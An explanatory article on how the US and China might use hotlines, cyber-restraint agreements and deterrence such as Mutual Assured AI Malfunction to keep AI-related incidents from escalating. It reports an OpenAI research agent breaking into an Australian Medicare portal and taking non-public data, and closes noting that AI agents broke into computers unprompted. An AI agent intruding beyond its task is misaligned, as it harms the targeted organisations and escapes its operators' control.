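# Crisis communication and cyber-restraint agreements between nuclear powers over AI

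## What is the danger, and what kinds of agreement are meant to reduce it?

Rival states use crisis communication channels and cyber-restraint agreements to keep an incident from growing into a war. Both are older than today's AI systems. A crisis communication channel is an agreed way for two governments or militaries to reach each other quickly; a hotline is the best-known form. A cyber-restraint agreement is a promise, binding or not, not to carry out certain operations against computer systems or to leave certain targets alone.

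Crisis communication and cyber-restraint agreements have entered discussions of AI because nuclear-armed states, above all the United States and China, now rely on AI for a growing share of their economies and some of their military work. AI systems can be attacked, and they can also do damage that nobody ordered. Either event could start a dispute between two nuclear powers before anyone in either government understands what happened.

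### Three ways a crisis could begin

A state might deliberately attack a rival's AI systems or the data centres (large buildings full of servers) that run them. Iran did something close to this in March 2026, when its drones or missiles hit three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. According to Amazon's account, carried by Fortune (2026), the two Emirati sites took direct hits, while the Bahraini site was damaged when a drone landed nearby. Yet the Bahraini site is the one that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed as a deliberate target, on the ground that such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. There is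 some basis for the claim about military use, since the US military runs some of its computing, including an AI model for intelligence work, on the same Amazon infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. It is not publicly known whether the strikes disrupted any of that work. The episode shows that a government at war may treat a data centre as a target, but it is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would respond to a strike on its own soil, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already at war.

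An AI system might also cause harm across a border without anyone ordering it to. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) inside the American company OpenAI was researching medical spending on request. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on official emails to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

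The harm was slight. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the United States and Australia are allies. If the agency had been a Chinese ministry, the same event would have been a break-in from a company in a rival state, left unexplained for almost twelve weeks.

The remaining possibility is that a military AI system malfunctions while two armed forces already face each other. A drone might cross a line its commander meant it to respect, or warning software might report an attack that is not happening. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists five ways military AI could raise the risk of war between the two countries. One is that many small improvements add up to a Chinese military edge, which requires no malfunction. The other four involve decision-making and information, uncrewed systems, surveillance, and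 command and communications links, and AI could malfunction in any of these areas during a standoff.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that another Washington think tank ran in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security. They played the government of a fictional nuclear power whose ally came under pressure from a nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and the other did not. In the opening round, this knowledge made no statistically significant difference to the strategies players chose. Most combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on military moves alone. But players worried that if they sent extra surveillance forces to the region, the rival's automated warning systems might mistake a show of resolve for deliberate escalation. They wanted direct communication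 with the rival's leaders to guard against that. With only 29 players and a rival whose moves the organisers had scripted, the lack of a difference between the groups proves little, and the players' wish for direct communication is the more useful result here.

### An invented case: the dark data centre

In a hypothetical crisis, China has begun a large naval exercise around Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory, and American warships are on their way. At three in the morning, the cooling plant of a large AI data centre in Arizona shuts down, and the servers overheat and switch off. A private company was training its newest model there, and the US Defense Department rented part of the site for intelligence analysis.

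The American government knows that the site is offline but not why. The cause could be an ordinary fault. Kahn cites Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, as saying that losing some of the chillers can put a whole data centre offline. A spy who broke in to copy the model could also have caused the outage by accidentally disturbing an unfamiliar control system. Or it could be sabotage, meaning deliberate damage or disruption, whereas espionage only takes information.

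Suspicion of China would be reasonable. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that China has built its hacking apparatus both for leverage in peacetime and for havoc in a conflict. But a pump can also fail on the worst possible night. In the first hours the government would have to find out:

- What has stopped working, and whether any of it served the armed forces. The worst answer would involve nuclear command and control: the people, sensors, computers and links through which leaders detect attacks and order the use of nuclear weapons.
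- Whether the cooling plant broke down or obeyed a command to stop, and whether the logs that would show this have survived.
- Whether anyone was inside the network, and if so whether the intruder only copied things or also changed them.
- Whom the intruder works for. It could be a state or a criminal gang. It could also be nobody, if the intruder is an AI agent that went beyond its task.
- Whether anything else is failing, such as other data centres, the power grid or satellites. One dark site and six dark sites are very different events.
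- What Chinese forces are doing at that moment, and whether it fits a plan that begins with a blackout in Arizona.
- What leaders in Beijing believe is going on, if they know about the failure at all.

Attribution, which means working out who caused a cyber incident and with what confidence, can be slow even in favourable conditions. The Medicare breach happened in peacetime, and the responsible company came forward to a friendly government, described the method and offered evidence. The Australian agency still took five days just to confirm that the weakness existed, according to Information Age. In the Arizona case, a president might have only hours to work out who was responsible, without a confession to go on. Chinese leaders would face the same questions if a data centre in Guizhou went dark while American ships were offshore.

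### How a small event becomes a large one

Escalation means that a conflict becomes more violent, or spreads to new places, weapons or targets. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, adds that this counts as escalation only if at least one side believes the conflict has crossed a threshold that matters. The two sides may place the thresholds differently, so they can disagree about whether a conflict has escalated even when they have the same facts.

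Some escalation is deliberate. Germany's leaders knew they were escalating the First World War when they began unrestricted submarine warfare, which they hoped would cripple the British war economy. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without realising that the act crosses a line for the other side. In late 1950 the American general Douglas MacArthur drove his troops through North Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and China entered the war. Escalation is accidental when the act itself was unintended. German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and Britain bombed Berlin the following night, which helped provoke the German bombing campaign against British cities.

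The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A state can try to deter deliberate escalation by convincing its rival that the step would bring punishment or would fail. (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the thesis that rivals will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's AI projects.) Threats do much less against inadvertent escalation, because a government that doesn't know where its rival's line is can't decide to stay behind it, and needs information instead. Accidents call for discipline and good engineering beforehand, and afterwards for a fast explanation that the other side can believe.

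It is hard to know where a rival's red lines are, even for familiar weapons. Mazarr and colleagues ask whether, in a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would regard air strikes on mainland military targets as more or less serious than attacks on Chinese satellites. They say analysts can usually answer such questions with only limited confidence. Analysts have even less evidence for judging how leaders would regard an attack on an AI data centre that is partly commercial and partly military.

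Not everyone is so worried about unintended events. An essay from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. The Korean example fits, since China's leaders chose to send in their army. But leaders can also make such choices because of false beliefs. In the Arizona case, a president would have to order a response, and might do so in the mistaken belief that China had struck first.

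Nuclear weapons make that conviction far more dangerous. A leader who fears that a rival is about to destroy the country's nuclear forces, or blind the sensors that would give warning, has a reason to use those forces before losing them, and nobody can recall a launched missile. Several of the 15 risk factors that Mazarr and colleagues identify concern this danger: actions that threaten command and control, look like part of a disarming strike on nuclear forces, or unsettle the nuclear balance. CSIS warns that a state trying to counter a rival's military algorithms has to avoid blinding the rival completely, or it may trigger something like the "dead hand", a fast, automated system that the Soviet Union developed to launch nuclear weapons. Even if the attacker wanted only to slow down some targeting software, the rival would have to guess at that intent, possibly without working displays.

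### Channels and promises

A channel carries information but doesn't commit anyone to restraint. A government can lie over it or not answer. It helps mostly with inadvertent and accidental escalation, where someone is missing a fact. In the Arizona case, American officials could use a channel to ask whether China had anything to do with the failure, and to explain that the extra patrols off Taiwan are a precaution. Chinese officials could deny involvement and offer to keep their ships inside the announced exercise area. They could make the same denial if China were responsible, so the Americans would have to weigh it against whatever evidence they could check. The Americans could check for themselves whether the ships stayed inside the area.

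A restraint agreement limits what a state may attack. The targets usually proposed for protection are critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and communications, though each state draws up its own list. If Washington and Beijing had promised not to attack each other's AI data centres, each would know in advance how seriously the other took such an attack, and planners on both sides would have one more reason to rule it out. The main weakness of such an agreement is that breaches are hard to detect. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a cyber intrusion may leave only a few lines in a log that the intruder has since edited. The agreement therefore needs a way to detect breaches, which again raises the problem of attribution. A communication channel also helps, because a government that suspects a breach can use it to ask the other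 side.

Diplomats call many of these arrangements confidence-building measures. Such measures, which include advance notice of a missile test, make a state's actions easier for a rival to interpret without limiting the state's weapons. They don't require friendly relations. CNAS recommended that the United States negotiate them with China on military AI, in a list of recommendations that opens with bold action to constrain China's progress in AI for military purposes. Reassurance can also be risky, because a government that shows how badly it wants to avoid a wider war may lead its rival to conclude that it is safe to push harder.

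These promises also differ in how firmly they bind. A treaty creates obligations under international law, and in the United States it ordinarily needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A political commitment is a public promise by leaders, for instance in a joint statement, that has no legal force. A government that breaks it loses trust and perhaps gets the same treatment in return. A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave, and it can exist without any text. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty that the nuclear powers have joined forbids every such use.

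According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and both governments announced it after a summit. AI incidents are serious events that harm an AI system or are caused by one. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) said it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still said that a coming dialogue would create the channel.

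## Why might one nuclear power attack another's AI projects?

A government might attack a rival's AI projects in peacetime because it fears what the rival could do once they succeed. Strategists call this motive preventive. The attacker would rather fight now than face a far stronger enemy later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, counts as preventive any use of armed force or related means, such as a cyberattack, to weaken an adversary ahead of a conflict that may or may not come. His definition appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while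 preventive war usually isn't. Much of the writing on AI uses the two terms interchangeably.

A nuclear power might attack a rival's AI projects out of fear that they will give the rival a new weapon, a motive that is older than AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that set off most of the current debate, describes two cases from the early nuclear age. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to keep it from getting one. In the early 1960s, American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites. In neither case was the fear strong enough to make a government attack, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and China in 1964.

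A nuclear power might fear that a rival will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them at nearly all mental work. According to Mueller, enthusiasts expect AGI to give the state that has it military and cyber power that nobody can defend against, defences that could stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics. A Chinese leader who believed half of this about an American project would have reason to worry, as would an American leader about a Chinese project.

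Rivals would find it hard to trust a pledge by the leading state never to use its AI to dominate anyone, because they could hold that state to account when it made the pledge but not when it had to keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it especially plausible where the leader can't bind itself in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the 2025 paper, argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

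Part of the fear is that a rival's developers might lose control of a very powerful AI system, which would endanger other countries even if the developers meant well. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the developing state's allies would have cause for alarm. Assurances of goodwill don't address this fear, though evidence that the system is safe might.

The state leading in AI can also have a motive to attack preventively. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, calls on the US government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations or military strikes could keep China, a nuclear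 power, from reaching AGI first. The strikes would hit the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China had finished developing it. Stokes is writing from outside government and proposes a study of these options, not an attack. He also wants officials to weigh the risk that strikes would start a general war. The arms analyst William Hartung, who works for a non-profit watchdog called the Project on Government Oversight, has called it "the height of recklessness" to strike a data centre because of what it might do in future.

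### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors think this dangerous motive could be made to keep the peace. Their thesis, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), goes roughly like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps even nuclear-armed ones. If it lost control of the system, the rivals would be in danger anyway.
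2. The rivals understand this, and would sooner risk a conflict than accept either outcome.
3. They have the means to interfere. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, and most AI companies have weak security.
4. A state that is considering a bid for dominance knows all of this, expects sabotage, and holds back.

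In Hendrycks and Khoja's view, the clearest trigger for the threat of attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. A country that starts this process a few months ahead could gain a lead that nobody can close. Ordinary AI development is not supposed to trigger the threat.

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack, so neither had anything to gain by starting one. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the rival has attacked anyone, because the rival's project looks like an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has a large gap,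 because China could respond with nuclear weapons and Iran couldn't. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM has an easier task than MAD, which has had to work for most of a century, because MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something they can verify.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to raise the pressure in steps. Their escalation ladder has these rungs:

1. Espionage against the rival's AI projects.
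2. Covert sabotage.
3. Overt cyberattack.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors call attacks on a rival's AI projects "maiming attacks". Starting low gives the target a chance to back down, and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step is enough. It also means that the lower rungs are crowded with events that look alike. The failed cooling plant in the Arizona case might belong on the second rung or the third, or it might be a broken pump. (Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to limit the damage, such as clearer communication about which projects are intolerable.)

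In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the 2025 paper on MAIM blurs whether it is a forecast or advice. A commenter defending the paper beneath their essay concedes that it could have been clearer, but says MAIM is both, because AI projects are easy to watch and cripple at the moment and states should try to keep them that way. The distinction matters because the forecast can be right even if the advice is bad. States might sabotage each other's AI without any of the stability that is supposed to follow.

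### Sabotage as a game

Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Root models the United States and China as two players pursuing AGI. In the simplest version, which they play once, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other.

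The structure is a prisoner's dilemma, as the table shows. The illustrative numbers are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, not Root's, and were originally used for the choice of whether to race. Only their order matters. Each box lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

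If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by sabotaging. The United States does better by sabotaging in either case, and since the table is symmetrical, Chinese leaders reason the same way. Both sabotage and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This outcome is called an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

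According to the textbooks, players who meet repeatedly can avoid mutual sabotage because each can punish the other later. Suppose each government gets 3 a round while both hold back. A government that sabotages first gets 4 that round, after which the two sabotage each other forever and get 2 a round. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives each round relative to the one before. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*), and sabotaging is worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *w* is 1/2 or more, so reasonably patient governments could leave each other's projects alone.

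Root nevertheless finds that repeated play, "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that a breakthrough on the way to AGI might produce) and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. A small change to the calculation suggests one reason (again an illustration, not Root's own derivation). Suppose that cheating also brings a chance *p* of a breakthrough that puts the cheat beyond punishment, so that it collects 4 in every later round. The threat of punishment then deters less, and holding back requires *w* to be at least 1/(2(1 − *p*)). If *p* is one in four, *w* has to be at least 2/3. If *p* is one in two, *w* has to be 1, and a government that cares even slightly less about the future than about the present will cheat.

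The worst outcome for either power is to hold back while the other sabotages its AI projects. If the first to attack can prevent the other from attacking at all, each also has a reason to attack first, because waiting risks that outcome.

Root's final extension is more hopeful. It adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse of AI, systems that don't do what their makers intended, and the spread of dangerous capabilities to others, and Root finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose that any sabotage, by one player or both, makes such disasters more likely and so lowers each player's score in the table by 2 points. Under mutual restraint, each player still scores 3. A player who sabotages alone now scores 2, the only victim scores −2, and under mutual sabotage each scores 0. The best response to sabotage is still sabotage, but the best response to restraint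 is now restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are therefore both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

This difference affects whether hotlines and promises can help. Talk is useless in the original game, because a government that believes its rival's promise to hold back still gains by breaking its own. In the changed game, that government has good reason to hold back too, so a believable assurance might be enough.

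The payoffs are hard to know. The 2 in the bottom right corner assumes that two nuclear powers can sabotage each other's most valuable projects without escalating further. If mutual sabotage carries a serious risk of nuclear war, its value could fall below 0, and a state under sabotage would do better to accept the damage than to respond in kind. The game then becomes chicken, where each side wants to be the one that attacks while the other does not retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly think the race itself is so dangerous that it serves nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. Another RAND study, which models a choice between accelerating towards AGI and holding back, also finds that a prisoner's dilemma could arise. The dilemma is therefore a reasonable worry, but whether it arises depends on what leaders think they stand to win and lose.

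### Is there a prize worth attacking for?

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another. To disarm a rival, a state would have to find and destroy its nuclear forces, a hugely complex operation that nobody can test in real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random, and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield looks even harder to build, and a desperate enemy could get round it by smuggling a bomb into a port. A state behind in AI would therefore keep its deterrent and have less reason to do anything extreme.

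In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr disputes the same premise on different grounds. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and thinks many of the gains will take years to turn into factories and weapons. On that view, there is no single moment when a rival is about to win everything.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes less from any one weapon than from the ability to invent and field new ones faster than anyone else can respond. They point out that most leading AI companies are planning for AI that does AI research, and that a government can't base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This is a fair reply to Mazarr, who predicts a gradual path. It is a weaker reply to Fearon, because a state that invents weapons faster would still have to stop every submarine.

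But leaders who fear that Fearon is wrong would have a preventive motive even if he is right. Mueller makes this point in the same volume, arguing that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A government might attack to stop a rival from acquiring the ability to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

### Can rivals see what they would need to see?

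Nuclear deterrence rests on events that are hard to miss, such as a missile launch. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI progress is much harder to observe. A rival can try to count chips and data centres, but it can't easily track new algorithms, which also matter. For example, senior US policymakers said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built far more cheaply than its American counterparts.

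Poor intelligence about a rival's AI projects leads to two kinds of error. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, and order sabotage. Or they might miss a real dash. Arnold worries that leaders would fear missing one so much that they would rather attack too early. Each side would also know that the other was reasoning this way, which gives both another reason to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had warned of the same thing in a March 2025 RAND commentary, writing of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

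Unclear red lines make the problem worse. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the development of the most advanced AI, tested MAIM against a seven-point checklist for deterrence and found the red lines to be its main weakness. A red line at automated AI research would come very late, since a state that crossed it might soon gain a decisive lead. AI's contribution to research also grows smoothly, so a state can advance without ever taking a step that plainly justifies an attack. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy agency knows less than they do. The plan is also circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state would need the inspections to know when to make the threat.

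Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments would have time to act, because most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years. Governments could also clarify vague lines over time by talking to each other. Even vague lines can work, they argue. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and although nobody knows exactly where that line is, no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

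Wildeford and Delaney cite a threat similar to the one in that last example, from the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review, as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it presumably gives data centres some protection too, which would make the threat to sabotage them much weaker.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This seems right, but it helps the thesis less than they suggest. The critics have still described a real danger, which MAIM has to reduce with inspections and agreed thresholds that do not exist yet.

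Sarah Kreps, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that rivals' ignorance of each other is the main source of danger, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She thinks the worst period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody can judge what anyone else has or intends, and compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster progress would shorten this period, provided the key governments can follow that progress through evidence such as published test results and visible computing use. AGI might then even help leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a given move.

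Kreps concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may lose out. Miles Brundage, another contributor, objects to the speed because competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and haste makes that worse. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years off, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer, the uncertain period is already short, and rushing through it gains little while leaving rivals even less time to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

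### Would the threat stop a determined state?

Sabotage may only delay a rival's AI work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training work elsewhere. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that successfully damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread across many places and owners, so broad damage is harder still. In the exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides' AI work but never halted it.

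Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or suffers a maiming attack. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, a state that presses on still has one chance in ten of winning, which it would lose by stopping. If losing the project is the only penalty, pressing on is better at any success rate short of certainty, so the threat has to include something worse to deter the state.

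Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its effort will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the consequences will outweigh the benefits. Denial is usually more stable. MAIM starts as denial, but MIRI concludes that if denial only delays a rival, MAIM has to rely on punishment. That means moving to the top of the escalation ladder, where states threaten things unrelated to AI.

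Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone completely. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protecting its projects, which slows it down. If the threat is tied to the riskiest methods, the state may choose safer ones. And if it ignores every warning, its rivals learn something about its intentions. These benefits are reasonable, but they amount to a slower race, and each round of sabotage could set off a crisis.

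The threat of such an attack may be hard to believe. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, and that today's AI projects are fragile enough for an attack short of full bombardment to matter. Both arguments can be true, because a state may be able to ruin one training run without being able to stop a national programme.

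The two sides also disagree about whether the saboteur needs to be identifiable. Wildeford and Delaney count the difficulty of identifying an attacker against MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is irrelevant, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if no one can identify the saboteur. But they also want early sabotage to warn the target that it has crossed a line, and anonymous sabotage does this poorly. If Chinese engineers can't tell why a training run failed, they don't learn that Washington objects to automated research, and they may not even learn that they were attacked.

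### Do the two governments think this way?

The evidence on Chinese thinking is thin and comes mostly through American analysts. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not expect to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. They see the competition as gradual, and care as much about using AI across the economy as about having the best model. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy what works and apply it better. That plan would give Beijing a reason to spy on American projects rather than sabotage them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control what a private American laboratory had built. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats China's expectations as an open question, and argues that the size of the gap between the two countries matters more than any fixed level of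 AI ability. If that is right, China could quickly become alarmed if the gap widened.

According to Mazarr, American officials and AI leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay there, which also weakens their motive to attack. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues at RAND examined six ways AI might contribute to a war, including shifts in the balance of power, and judged that AI probably wouldn't cause the next major war.

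People who accept that the motive could still grow disagree about whether to protect the data centres. MAIM depends on keeping them vulnerable, because rivals cannot deter a project they cannot sabotage. Mazarr argues that MAD was stable because each side could survive a first strike and hit back, so the United States should disperse and protect its AI infrastructure until attacking it looks pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI sector. To a rival that believed in MAIM, a country following this advice would seem to be preparing to pull ahead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) write that a world relying on sabotage would have little room for error, because security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing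 the models, yet weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

Mueller expects open war between great powers to remain the easiest kind of attack to deter, because the losses it would bring are so obvious. People who order smaller attacks expect to lose less and risk less, and can deny them more easily. If one nuclear power does attack another's AI projects for preventive reasons, it will therefore probably begin with a covert attack that the victim may struggle to distinguish from espionage or an ordinary fault.

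## How could an accident or an act of spying be mistaken for an attack?

A spy and a saboteur both have to start by getting into the network, collecting passwords, gaining administrator rights and leaving a way back in. They differ only at the end, when the spy copies files and the saboteur corrupts or deletes them. A defender who finds an intruder before that point has to guess whether the goal is spying or sabotage.

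### Spying that looks like preparation

Ben Buchanan, an American political scientist, named this problem in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. It is a version of the older security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe, and they arm too. Buchanan gives two reasons why the dilemma is severe in computer networks. First, operations against a well-defended network can take months or years to prepare, so a government that might want to disrupt a rival's systems in a crisis has to break in long beforehand. Second, governments also break in to defend themselves, because the best warning of a coming cyberattack is often on the attacker's own computers. A government that finds an intruder in its network can't safely assume the purpose is defensive, and may respond with intrusions of its own, which the other side will eventually find.

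In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update to network software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers received it. When the news broke that December, Senator Richard Durbin compared the operation to a declaration of war. Three weeks later, US agencies described it as intelligence gathering. They based this on what the intruders had done so far, which was to select a small fraction of the victims and copy their data, but the same back door could have carried destructive code.

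Defenders can sometimes infer from the target whether an intruder means to spy or to sabotage. American officials read Chinese intrusions into water and power companies as preparation for sabotage partly because such companies hold few secrets worth stealing. An AI company as a target gives no such clue, because it has both model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a spy would want to copy, and training runs, which a saboteur would want to ruin. An administrator's password may give access to both.

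### Systems that serve both civilians and nuclear forces

A victim can also misjudge how much the attacker meant to hit. Armed forces use some of the same satellites, radars and communication links for nuclear and conventional operations, so an attack intended to win a conventional battle can also weaken nuclear command and control. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) and a more recent article by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment among the main works on the subject.

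In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) is especially concerned with early warning. American satellites that detect the heat of missile launches would warn of a nuclear attack, but they also help shoot down conventional missiles. So in a war over Taiwan, Chinese commanders would have an ordinary military reason to blind them. American leaders might mistake this for the first step in a nuclear strike, an error Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

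Even if they believed that China had no such plan, they might still feel pressure to escalate. They would want those satellites to help intercept incoming missiles if a nuclear war came later. Each lost sensor makes interception harder, so they have a reason to act while they still can. Acton calls this period the damage-limitation window. Both mechanisms can affect a government that is confident its own nuclear weapons would survive, whereas older theories of crisis instability start from the fear of losing them.

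The argument applies to other nuclear powers too. In *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, Panda and Acton point out that American war plans rely on cutting an enemy's leaders off from their forces, and they worry about how Kim Jong Un would interpret such an operation in Korea. In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think even a local conventional war could quickly grow into a global nuclear one. They think politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate this risk because they assume escalation would be deliberate.

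AI data centres could become entangled in the same way, though public evidence that this has already happened is patchy. In December 2022 the US Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, for work ranging from unclassified to top secret. In 2025 it signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Cloud companies run the most secret work on separate systems, away from the public internet. That reduces the overlap with civilian users such as banks and delivery apps, but an outsider may still not know which buildings handle military work.

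Less is public about China. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a Chinese military network that uses AI and cloud computing to combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air and in space, but leaves open whether any of it runs on commercial machines. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI products, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence that the Chinese military isn't seeking an AI to make launch decisions, but weaker evidence about entanglement, because a system can be important to nuclear forces without making decisions.

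Suppose that the intelligence work at the Arizona data centre that went offline included searching satellite images for China's truck-mounted nuclear missiles. The United States would find it harder to track those missiles, and a Pentagon planner might conclude that China was hiding them before using them. But a Chinese intruder trying to steal a commercial model might not have known that the site had a military tenant.

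### Agents that act without orders

In both kinds of misreading described so far, somebody chose to break in. But in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to.

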